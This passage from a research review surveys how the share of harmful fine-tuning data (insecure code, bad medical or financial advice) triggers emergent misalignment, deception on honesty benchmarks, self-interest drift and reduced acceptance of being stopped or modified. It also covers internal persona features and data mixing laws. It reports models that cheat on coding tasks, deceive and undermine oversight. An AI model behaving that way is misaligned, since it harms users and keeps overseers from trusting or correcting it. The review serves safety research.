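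The formula also can't explain why Gemma learned the behavior from 50,000 targeted lists alone. Without clean data, L can't exceed a / (a + c), or 0.03, however many targeted examples there are. The formula doesn't distinguish between lists that the teacher wrote for Michael and lists to which the experimenters added his name afterwards, though the second kind had a stronger effect. Without clean data, 30,000 of the second kind made Qwen answer Michael in German 28 to 70% of the time.

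The formula leaves out batch size and the choice of optimizer, though both could determine whether a student learned anything. It also predicts that adding clean lists to 500 targeted ones can only help, but in the experiments the best rates fell from 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists to 0% and 2% with 200,000.

The formula also doesn't match the results of a version of the experiment in which the teacher was misaligned instead of German-speaking. Under the formula, more examples of both kinds should always strengthen the effect. With the illustrative constants, L rises from 0.75 for 4,743 targeted and 95,257 clean lists to 0.98 for 150,000 of each. But the students' rate of misaligned answers to Michael fell from 70% to 26%.

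## Harmful advice and insecure code, and where a threshold appears

Published thresholds for emergent misalignment range from about 1% harmful data to 90%. Much of this range comes from how researchers test the models, though models also differ in how easily they change. In one experiment, the same fine-tuned weights had a threshold of 50% or 90% depending on whether the model reasoned before answering.

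In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow narrow fine-tuning. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, all answered with insecure code. The same code had little effect when it appeared to serve an educational purpose. Because every answer was insecure, the experiment did not show how the effect depends on the share of insecure answers.

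### Health advice at 25%, insecure code at 75%

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ran a replacement sweep on GPT-4o. (A different Wang and colleagues proposed the Lethal Dose Conjecture.) They generated 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. Training on wrong answers alone made GPT-4o broadly misaligned whatever the subject, and subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. In the sweep, they kept the total at 6,000 examples and replaced varying shares of the correct health answers with subtly wrong ones, or of the secure code with insecure code.

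Misalignment appeared at a dose of 25% (1,500 examples) for health advice and 75% (4,500 examples) for code, where it was still mild. The test had 44 prompts, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

The test may explain part of the gap. Ten of the 44 prompts were about health, so a model that had only learned to give bad health advice could have scored above zero. Models trained on code sometimes answered in code, which the grader did not count as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, which counts misalignment as emergent only if both the prompt and the content of the answer are outside the training subject. This would exclude bad health advice from a model trained to give it.

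The two kinds of data also produce different misbehavior. In Wang's experiments, models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Two models with the same misalignment rate can therefore pose different risks, and the 25% and 75% thresholds apply to somewhat different behaviors.

### Errors on the training subject

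Bad training data should also make a model worse at the subject it was trained on. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) measured both effects in GPT-4o in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*. They trained it on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, of which 10 to 90% were incorrect, with three seeds per mixture. A language model rated the trained models' answers to 100 questions on the training subject. The table gives the percentage rated poor or dangerous after training on obviously wrong answers, calculated from the group's counts. The last column gives the rate of "evil" answers to questions unrelated to finance.

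| Incorrect share | Code | Finance | Health | Law | Finance model: "evil" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| 75% | 29 | 58 | 56 | 41 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 49 | 85 | 77 | 90 | 22.5 |

At a dose of 50%, about a tenth of the answers on the training subject were bad, but the finance model still gave no "evil" answers, so answers on the subject got worse before "evil" answers appeared. With subtle errors in finance, both problems appeared together. Neither was visible at 50%, while a dose of 75% produced bad financial answers at a rate of 6% and "evil" answers at a rate of 5%. Code models gave no "evil" answers at any dose.

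Ouyang and colleagues write in their abstract that 10 to 25% incorrect data dramatically degrades performance on the subject, but in their results section they call the effect of the same doses insignificant, which fits the table. The abstract's claim seems to come from comparing the fine-tuned models with untouched GPT-4o, which gave 89 excellent answers to the finance questions. The fine-tuned models gave 16 at a dose of 10%, 14 at 25% and 17 at 50%. Since five times as many wrong answers did not lower that number, the drop from 89 probably came from fine-tuning itself, perhaps because the training answers were shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's own. Training a copy only on correct answers would have settled this, but the group used the untouched model as its zero-dose baseline.

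The zeros in the last column are also uncertain, because the reported rates appear to be based on only about 20 to 40 answers (22.5%, for example, is 9 out of 40). A model with a true rate of 7% has about a 5% chance of giving no "evil" answers in 40. The group's table of "evil" rates for health repeats the finance figures exactly, so readers cannot check whether the group's health models agree with Wang's 25% threshold.

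### Secure code and general chat as clean data

Thresholds for insecure code differ even more than those for advice. Wang's group found mild misalignment on ordinary questions when insecure code made up 75% of the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found almost none on ordinary questions at 90%, but they found plenty at 20% when the prompt resembled a coding task. A likely reason for the difference between the two groups' results is that Wang's group mixed insecure code with secure code, whereas Dubiński's group mixed it with general chat.

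When the clean data are secure code, good and bad answers follow the same kind of request, and nothing in the request predicts which will come. The model therefore can't fit the data by behaving badly only in a coding context. It has to become somewhat more likely to write insecure code in general, and any change in its broader character can't be confined to one context. When the clean data are chat, the model can confine the change to coding requests, as described earlier. The chat examples also train it to behave well on the kind of question used in the usual test. Chat should therefore suppress misalignment on ordinary questions more effectively than secure code does. This explanation is an inference, because neither group compared the two kinds of clean data on the same test.

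Ouyang's group also used secure code and saw no misalignment at 90%. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Wang's, because a mild effect could easily go unnoticed in a few dozen answers.

The order of the training data also matters. Wang's group took a model trained only on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. Mixing 1,500 secure examples into a training set with 4,500 insecure ones did not prevent misalignment. A clean example therefore had far more effect at the end of training than in the mixture, at least on prompts that don't resemble the insecure-code data.

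### Task and difficulty

Advice and code differ in both subject and task. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied these separately in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They wrote harmful and harmless answers to prompts in three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on harmful answers from one combination of domain and task at a time and tested it on all twelve.

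Misalignment spread more readily to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice too. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because in both the model can tell the user what to do. Llama and OLMo models gave similar results.

Askin and colleagues did not vary the fine-tuning dose, but their finding suggests another reason for code's higher threshold in Wang's sweep. Most of the 44 test prompts ask for advice or opinions, which is the task that fine-tuning on bad health answers trains. A language model also rated how much room each prompt left for a coherent but misaligned answer, and the prompts with more room drew more misaligned answers after fine-tuning. An open question about a risky investment leaves much more room than a request to summarize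 a passage of mathematics. A test made up of such summary requests would show a higher threshold for the same model.

The group built an artificial language to vary task difficulty. Each prompt was a random sequence of "steps", each written as a short string of tokens, and each task was a rule for choosing which steps to repeat. Every task had two valid answers, such as the last step or the first. The group arbitrarily designated one as aligned, trained a small model to give it, and then fine-tuned the model on the other answer in a single domain. The change spread most widely to other domains on the tasks the model had learned best. This pattern, which rests on only six tasks, was weaker but still present after the group accounted for hard tasks being harder to change.

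They also varied how often the "misaligned" answer appeared in pretraining. This made little difference for the easiest task, where the change from fine-tuning spread to 15 to 18% of answers in other domains whether the pretraining share was 32.5% or 100%. For the hardest task, the spread rose from about 7% to 15%. The effect of a fine-tuning dose can therefore depend on the pretraining data. But neither answer in this artificial language is harmful, so the result concerns how a learned rule spreads and may not apply to malicious behavior.

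### Dishonesty at a dose of 1%

The lowest published threshold is for dishonesty. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed harmful medical answers into general instruction data and tested the resulting models on MASK, which first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to contradict that belief. In one scenario, the model has to reassure customers about a product under investigation for harmful substances.

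When 1% of the training data was harmful, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% lower than the untouched model's and more than 30% lower than that of a copy trained only on the general instructions. If the instruction set had 10,000 examples, as in the group's control run, 1% is about 100 harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by only 8%. These are relative changes, so they can't be compared directly with percentage-point changes in other experiments.

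On a second test, DeceptionBench, a model reasons before answering, and the test counts answers that contradict correct reasoning. The percentages of deceptive answers were as follows:

| Harmful share | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 21.7 | 26.9 |
| 0% | 18.9 | 25.7 |
| 2% | 22.8 | – |
| 5% | 25.0 | 21.1 |
| 10% | 26.1 | 26.0 |
| 20% | 26.3 | 23.5 |
| 30% | – | 30.6 |
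| 50% | – | 26.7 |

Hu and colleagues place the threshold at 2% for Qwen and around 30% for Llama. Each rate is based on about 180 questions, so Qwen's rise between 0 and 2% amounts to seven answers, and the difference between two rates has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. Qwen's steady rise is more persuasive than any single measurement. Llama's rates go up and down without a pattern, the rate at 50% is almost the same as at 0%, and the 30% threshold rests on a single high value.

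The MASK result is harder to dismiss, but what it measures is debatable. In *Position*, a critique of research on humanlike misbehavior in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that role-play tests such as MASK don't clearly separate deception from following instructions. A model that becomes more willing to play an assigned role would look more dishonest on such a test.

Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed about the same at doses up to 20%, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed any change in honesty.

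Hu's group also set the dose less directly. They simulated conversations between Llama and users seeking therapy, varied the share of users with biased or unhealthy attitudes, and trained Llama on the 10,000 conversations that users rated highest. Deceptive answers rose from 27.9% with no biased users to 30.5% with 10%, 33.5% with half and 36.5% when all users were biased. The rise at 10% is within the noise. The share of biased users may also not match their share of the training data, because conversations were selected by rating and biased users may have given high ratings more or less often than others.

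### A few hundred harmful examples on their own

Hu's 100 examples were mixed with thousands of clean ones. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained only on harmful examples and varied their number. Training OLMo 3 7B on the full set of 5,900 pieces of bad career advice produced a misalignment rate of about 45%. A random 5% of the set, or roughly 300 examples, produced a slightly higher rate. A random 1% was too little to have a substantial effect in one pass over the data.

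In these experiments, saturation therefore began at or before 300 examples. Wang's group needed 1,500 subtly wrong health answers to see any misalignment, but those were mixed with 4,500 correct answers to the same kind of question. Closely matched clean data may raise the number of bad examples needed, which the unrelated text in the backdoor experiments did not do. The evidence for this is weak, because the two groups used different models, subjects and judges.

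The effect also depends on which examples make up the dose. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing its gradient, the direction in which training on it would adjust the weights, with the gradient that would make misaligned answers more likely. They checked the estimates by retraining, with 12 runs for each selection of data. One selection of 5% of the data gave a misalignment rate of 20%, and another of the same size gave 60%. Removing a random fifth of the full set had almost no effect, whereas removing the least influential fifth raised the rate from 45% to almost 55%.

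A classifier's harmfulness ratings for the examples predicted these differences less well, and the most influential examples varied between models. So two training sets with the same dose of advice rated equally harmful can produce quite different results.

### The same weights with and without reasoning

Kaplan's sweep has the most closely spaced doses and the most careful error analysis of these experiments. It used nested doses of subtly harmful answers to 6,000 medical questions, as described in the first section. The main test had 30 questions about self-interest, each worded six ways, which tested whether the model would decline money, access or autonomy beyond what its task required. Another 30 questions tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Kaplan asked each model every question twice and measured drift, the change in the percentage of aligned answers relative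 to the copy trained only on correct advice.

Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, and a setting turns this off. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't have a reasoning phase. The first three columns give drift on the self-interest questions, in percentage points, and the last two give the percentage of harmful answers to 240 new medical questions.

| Harmful share | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Medical, Qwen on | Medical, Qwen off |
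|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, drift appears to have a threshold. It was undetectable at every dose up to 75%, including 1, 5 and 7.5%, but reached 8.7 points at 90%. Kaplan trained only one copy each at 90, 95 and 99%, but all three drifted by about 9 to 14 points, so the change at high doses is probably real. With reasoning off, the same weights drifted more at each higher dose, and so did Llama's. The harmful medical answers followed the same pattern. Their true rates are higher than the table shows because the classifier recognized only 77% of answers known to be harmful.

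Drift occurred with financial as well as medical data. Training Llama on 100% risky financial advice lowered its aligned answers by 41 points relative to training on prudent advice. In Qwen with reasoning on, the drop was 6 points, and it was no longer significant when Kaplan excluded replies that misunderstood the question.

The effect required training. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the prompt of the original Qwen model, as if it had written them. Its answers did not drift, although it ran out of tokens more often before finishing its reasoning.

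### How reasoning keeps the drift out of the answers

To find out how much reasoning this takes, Kaplan cut it off after a fixed number of tokens and made the model answer. Drift on the self-interest questions was as follows:

| Reasoning allowed | 75% harmful | 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | −20.9 | −39.8 |
| 256 tokens | −4.7 | −20.4 |
| 1,024 tokens | −1.7 | −15.6 |
| 4,096 tokens | −4.4 | −16.9 |

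A few sentences reduced the drift by about four fifths in the 75% copy and by half in the 100% copy. In most of the 256-token runs, Kaplan cut the model off before it had finished reasoning.

Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either a row of dots or one repeated sentence about thinking carefully. In the 75% copy, drift was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with either filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. Filler with real content did not work, because most answers that followed a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto were about the trip. The effect of the meaningless filler is uncertain, since it was statistically distinguishable from no reasoning in only one of four comparisons.

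Kaplan used a classifier to score the end of the model's reasoning and check whether it reached a selfish conclusion but then wrote an acceptable answer. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in under 2% of replies. At a dose of 100%, aligned reasoning before a misaligned answer was more common than the reverse.

Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may let the original safety training take effect. Finally, reasoning makes every copy more aligned, which leaves less room for differences at the top of the scale.

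The log-odds used earlier for refusals give a rough estimate of how much of the difference between the two curves a ceiling explains. With reasoning off, the 0% copy gave aligned answers 87.8% of the time and the 75% copy 57.4%, a drift of 30.4 points, or 1.68 in log-odds. With reasoning on, the 0% copy gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time. The same fall in log-odds from there would put the 75% copy at 84.2%, a drift of 12.4 points, but the measured drift was 1.2. For the 100% copy, the same calculation predicts a drift of 20.4 points, and the measured drift was 12.1. A ceiling can therefore account for a good part of the difference, but reasoning must also have reduced the effect of the harmful training itself.

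### How small a change a test can detect

Kaplan's no-reasoning curve drifts by 4.7 points at a dose of 25%, but the test could not reliably detect a change that small. Working out such a limit starts with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Over 40 comparisons, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in two cases, the number expected by chance.

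The minimum detectable drift follows from the standard error, the typical size of the random error in a measured difference. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a change when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly that large, random error would push half of all measurements below the line. For 80% of them to clear it, the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

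minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

For the 25% copy with reasoning off, the limit was 8.0 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.9. The measured 4.7 points are only 1.6 standard errors from zero. If the true drift were 4.7 points, a test of this size would detect it about 38% of the time. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, detecting 4.7 points with the usual 80% reliability would take about

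30 × (8.0 / 4.7)² ≈ 87 questions

A real change can still produce a result below the limit. Kaplan calculates that the 25% data are compatible with a drift of up to 9.2 points, so they don't settle whether any drift occurred. The 75% copy with reasoning on was within 3 points of zero, which is good evidence of no large change in that setting. On the new medical questions with reasoning off, the 25% copy gave harmful answers 8% of the time, compared with none for the 0% copy. So in this experiment the threshold was 50% for self-interest and 25% or lower for bad medical advice.

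The null test doesn't cover every source of error. Readings of the untouched model varied by up to 3 points between servers. Kaplan measured the 75% copy without reasoning in three separate experiments and got drifts of 30.4, 20.9 and 22.9 points. The direction of the drift is beyond doubt, but any single measurement of its size is imprecise.

Measuring rare behaviors requires much larger tests. Kaplan estimates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Repeated answers to the same question are not independent, so a hundred answers to each of eight questions provide much less information than one answer to each of 800 questions. Averaging can also hide an effect. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of behavior, the overall score did not change detectably at a dose of 100%, although aligned answers about self-interest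 fell by about 18 points.

### When scoring turns a slope into a step

Most of these experiments sort answers into misaligned and acceptable, and a cutoff of this kind can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that each answer has a severity, that the average severity rises in a straight line from 0 to 4 as the dose goes from 0 to 100%, and that the experimenter counts only answers above 3 as misaligned. If individual answers vary around the average in a normal bell curve, the rate of misaligned answers depends on how widely they vary:

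| Dose | Average severity | Rate, standard deviation 1 | Rate, standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 1 | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 75% | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 4 | 84% | 98% |

From the last column, an experimenter would report a threshold somewhere above 50%, even though the answers got worse by the same amount with each added percentage point. Changing the cutoff to 2 would lower the apparent threshold by 25 percentage points.

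Wang's group used a cutoff on a graded rubric, so a gradual change could still produce their scores of 0% at low doses. Reporting the average severity as well would help distinguish a gradual change from a threshold. Paulo's group counted answers below 3 on a scale of 0 to 9 as misaligned and found the same overall patterns when they used the average score.

A graded scale can also miss small changes. Kaplan had a second judge rate the answers from 1 to 7. With reasoning on, these ratings also showed essentially no change at a dose of 75%. The 0% copy had received the top score on 97% of its answers. When almost every acceptable answer gets a 7, a seven-point scale works much like a pass-or-fail one, and a slightly more selfish answer may still get the top score.

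The measured misalignment rate also depends on how answers are scored. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judges and cutoff rules, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. One of the choices was whether an answer exactly at the cutoff counted. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual data, such as unpopular tastes in art, and the judge rated 5.9% of its coherent answers misaligned. A rate of 5% at a low dose of harmful data is therefore evidence of a threshold only if a copy of the model trained on comparable harmless data scores lower.

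### Internal readings against behavior

A model's internal activity often changes at doses where its answers look normal. Wang's group used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They looked for features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then tested which ones affected misalignment. A "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Adding it to GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. In the dose series, the feature's activity rose substantially at 5% bad data, for both code and health advice, while the misalignment score was still zero.

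An exploratory forum study by an independent researcher found a similar gap in two small Llama models trained on medical advice. At a dose of 5%, the models' internal activity had already moved 28% of the way from that of a harmlessly trained copy to that of a fully harmful one. Judges noticed little change in the answers until the dose reached 100%, or 50% with prompts optimized for the purpose.

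Kaplan's internal readings rose much later. They tracked how far the model's activity had moved along a direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift in the 100% copy:

| Harmful share | Internal reading | Self-interest drift, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | −1% | – |
| 25% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 49% | 35% |
| 75% | 71% | 71% |
| 90% | 94% | 84% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

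The studies may disagree at low doses because they measured different things. The forum study measured the overall distance between two models' activity, which can't be negative and counts every difference, including random ones between training runs. Even two harmless copies trained with different seeds would be some distance apart. Kaplan's measurement can be positive or negative, so unrelated changes can cancel. Wang's feature was selected because it controls misalignment, which makes its rise at 5% harder to explain as noise. That feature may be especially sensitive, or GPT-4o may change at lower doses than Qwen.

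A serious objection to treating such readings as a better measure of the threshold is that a model can change internally without behaving differently, and only its behavior affects people. Gupta and colleagues point out that a feature can predict a behavior without causing it. One reading in Kaplan's data was misleading. Training on correct advice moved the power-seeking measure about twice as far as the harmful content added afterward did, but it did not make the answers more selfish.

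The results without reasoning are the best reply to the objection. With reasoning on, the 75% copy appeared to support the objection completely, because its internal state had moved most of the way while its answers about self-interest had hardly changed. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the same copy gave far more selfish answers. The internal shift did affect conduct, but only in a setting that the first test left out. Users and operators choose that setting because shorter reasoning saves time and money.

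Wang's group also trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. It scored 0% on the 44-prompt misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight.

The reply is weaker at very low doses. Kaplan did not report behavior without reasoning below a dose of 25%, and at 25% the drift in self-interest was too small to detect. The best evidence that a few percent of harmful advice can affect behavior is Hu and colleagues' result on MASK, where a 1% dose lowered Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score by a quarter. They did not measure that model's internals, so it isn't known whether internal and behavioral measurements would have changed at the same dose.

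## Predicting a dose curve before training

Each point on a dose curve takes at least one training run, so developers would like to predict the curve from a few small runs or from the data alone. Small runs can predict a model's loss on a broad kind of text, such as code or Wikipedia articles, often to within a few percent. They are much less reliable when the curve jumps, and a predicted loss doesn't show how often the model will refuse or deceive. For fine-tuning, a forecaster that uses only the data can estimate the probability that each dataset will cause misbehavior, but so far it doesn't predict a dose curve.

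### Data mixing laws

A data mixing law is a formula for the loss on one kind of text as a function of the training mixture. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, introduced the name and the best-known version. They trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of GitHub code and web text. Once they subtracted a constant from the loss on either kind of text, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as that kind's share of the training data rose. For M domains, or sources of text, they extended this to

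L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 r_1 + t_i2 r_2 + … + t_iM r_M)

The symbols are

- L_i, the loss on held-out text from domain i
- r_j, the share of domain j in the training data
- c_i, the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove
- k_i, a positive number that scales the part that depends on the mixture
- t_ij, the effect of training on domain j on the loss in domain i, negative if it helps

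If domain j is the targeted data, r_j is the dose and the formula is a dose curve for loss.

The group fitted the law to 24 mixtures of code, books and web text and predicted the losses for eight others. The average error was about 0.04 for code and under 0.01 for the other two. Always guessing the middle of the observed range would have given errors of 0.88 for code and 0.10 to 0.13 for the others. A formula with a separate exponential for each domain did about as well, but the group chose the law because it has fewer constants. Shares can't go below 0 or above 100%, so predicting a new mixture mostly means interpolating between tested ones, which many formulas can do.

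For an example with two domains, let x be the share of code and 1 − x the share of text, and suppose that neither helps with the other. With constants chosen for illustration,

code loss = 1 + 2e^(−4x)

text loss = 3 + 0.5e^(−4(1 − x))

The last column gives the average loss for a developer who expects 20% of the model's use to be code:

| Code share | Code loss | Text loss | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
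| 0% | 3.000 | 3.009 | 3.007 |
| 25% | 1.736 | 3.025 | 2.767 |
| 50% | 1.271 | 3.068 | 2.708 |
| 75% | 1.100 | 3.184 | 2.767 |
| 100% | 1.037 | 3.500 | 3.007 |

The developer can calculate the unknown constants from three evenly spaced runs. The code loss falls by 0.465 between 25 and 50% code and by 0.171 between 50 and 75%, so the first drop is 2.72 times the second. Dividing the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.0, by the spacing of 0.25 gives the rate of 4. Substituting this rate into the equations for the runs gives the other two constants.

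To choose a mixture, the developer minimizes the weighted average. If code makes up a share w of the expected use, the minimum is at

x = 1/2 + (1/8) × ln(4w / (1 − w))

This gives 50% code for w = 20% and 40% code for w = 10%. The best training mixture has a higher share of code than the expected use because, in this example, extra data lowers the code loss much more than the text loss.

Small errors in the three runs cause larger errors in predictions outside the tested range. If the measured loss at 50% code were 0.02 too high, the calculated rate would be 3.4 instead of 4, and the predicted code loss at a dose of zero would be 2.77 instead of 3.00. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods for choosing mixtures performed inconsistently because they set the constants of their laws inaccurately.

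Ye and colleagues also avoided training a full-size model on every mixture. For each of 20 mixtures, they trained models with 70 to 410 million parameters on 30 billion tokens. They then used scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with longer training and larger models, to estimate the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model after 100 billion tokens. They fitted the mixing law to these estimates and trained the large model on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. It matched the final loss of a model trained on the default mixture after 73% of the training steps.

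In another experiment, they continued training a small model on its original data mixed with Python code. From four mixtures, they correctly predicted the share of Python at which the loss on the original data would stay unchanged. Toxicologists use the same approach to find a benchmark dose.

### Extrapolating to larger models

Later laws include model size and the amount of data in the formula itself. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, proposed

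L = E + 1 / (C_1 r_1^γ_1 + … + C_M r_M^γ_M) + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants to fit. The mixture and the scale appear in separate terms, so the best mixture is the same for every model size. As *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, points out, this amounts to assuming that the ranking of mixtures hardly changes with scale. A second version of the law lets A and B depend on the mixture, so that the best mixture can shift.

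Shukor and colleagues fitted both versions to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and tested them on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The first version's average error ranged from 0.31% on C4 to 4.45% on Wikipedia. The second lowered the Wikipedia error to 2.09% but raised the GitHub error from 1.17% to 2.51%. In separate tests, a good fit required about 10 different mixtures when there were four domains and about 20 when there were six or eight.

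Prediction errors of a few percent can be as large as the effect of the dose. In the two-domain example, raising the code share from 0 to 50% changes the text loss by only 2%, so a prediction with a 2% error could be off by as much as the whole effect.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, compared several laws on the same 64 models, each with 1 billion parameters and a different mixture of 17 domains. They fitted the laws to some of the models and predicted the losses of the rest:

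| Law | Constants per domain | Relative error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 19 | 6.99% | 0.059 |
| Shukor and colleagues | 35 | 2.21% | 0.052 |
| Dai and Zheng | 5 | 1.53% | 0.034 |

Ye's law looks much worse than Shukor's by relative error but only slightly worse by absolute error. Dai and Zheng's law is the most accurate by either measure, and it also has the fewest constants:

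L_i = E_i + c_i / x_i^b_i + A_i / (D r_i)^a_i

In the theory, all domains need the same basic skills, but each also has specialized skills that compete for the model's limited capacity. Domain i gets capacity x_i, which depends on the shares of all the domains. The law's last term depends on D r_i, the number of tokens from domain i. The law therefore includes both the share of the targeted data and its token count.

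Dai and Zheng used only 122-million-parameter models to choose a data mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model reached the same loss with their mixture as with one from Shukor's law, even though that law was based on data from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports the largest extrapolation. Li, Gu and Zhang used mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token. They fitted their law to models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active) and applied it to one with 55 billion (1.2 billion active). The resulting mixture scored a weighted average of 53.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 52.6% for Shukor's law, 51.9% for Ye's and 49.6% for the best of many hand-designed mixtures. The lead over Shukor's law is small. On the programming benchmark HumanEval,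 the 3-point difference is five problems out of 164, and Shukor's mixture did better on both mathematics tests.

According to the fitted law, the best share of general knowledge data grows with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code shrink. If that is right, the best mixture for a small model has too little general knowledge data for a large one.

Shukor's law also assumes that the model never sees the same text twice. Sedova and colleagues fitted a law that accounts for repetition and tested it on their largest models, which they had left out of the fit. A simpler law that treated all tokens as interchangeable failed completely.

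### Sharp transitions in learning facts

All of these laws assume that loss changes smoothly with the mixture. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* describes a case where it doesn't. Gu, Lyu and colleagues generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed the biographies with web text and pretrained models on 32 billion tokens. They then tested whether the models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

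With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of the facts at doses of 10 to 25%, and its accuracy rose steadily only above about 30%. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model was still near zero at 30% but reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Similar jumps appeared in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and also when model size increased at a fixed dose. Validation loss also changed abruptly, so the transition is not an artifact of how accuracy was scored.

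Longer training hardly helped. At a dose of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model's accuracy was still near zero after 512 billion tokens of training, during which it saw each biography about 3,000 times. The group fitted a power law to the number of steps needed to reach 40% accuracy at doses of 30% and above. At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as the power law predicted.

Ye's formula can't reproduce such a curve. When the targeted data help, an exponential curve falls most steeply at a dose of zero and then flattens out, whereas this one stays flat until the threshold. An experimenter who tested the small model only at doses of 10 to 25% would conclude that the biographies have no effect.

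Gu's group explains the threshold by limited capacity. Suppose that a model can store M units of information, and that its loss on web text falls with capacity as C + A / M^α. If biographies make up a share r of the data, one more unit of capacity for web text lowers the total loss by about

(1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

One more unit for biographies lowers it by r × p, where p is how often a given fact comes up within the biographies. A model that minimizes its total loss should therefore store biographies only if

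r / (1 − r) > αA / (p × M^(α+1))

Below this point, every unit of capacity is better used on web text, so the model learns no biographies. Above it, storing a fact is worth more than the last bit of web text. All the facts are equally frequent and therefore equally valuable, so the model keeps storing them until it runs out of facts or the web text it would have to give up becomes more valuable than another fact.

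The formula also predicts how the threshold depends on model size. The group measured an α of 0.283 on web text, so a model ten times as large should learn facts about 19 times rarer (10^1.283). In an experiment with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was 1.152, or facts about 14 times rarer. In the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models also answered questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects, and the relationship roughly followed a power law.

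Because p matters as much as r, a model can learn more facts from fewer biographies. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies even at a dose of 30%, which was high enough to harm its general ability. The group then discarded half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, at a dose low enough to preserve general ability. The model correctly answered 37% of the questions about the full set. When the group kept 62.5% of the biographies instead, accuracy was near zero.

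These results seem to conflict with those for backdoors, where 250 documents were enough however small their share of the training data. The difference may be due to how much the model has to store, since one rule covers every document with the trigger while each biography adds its own facts.

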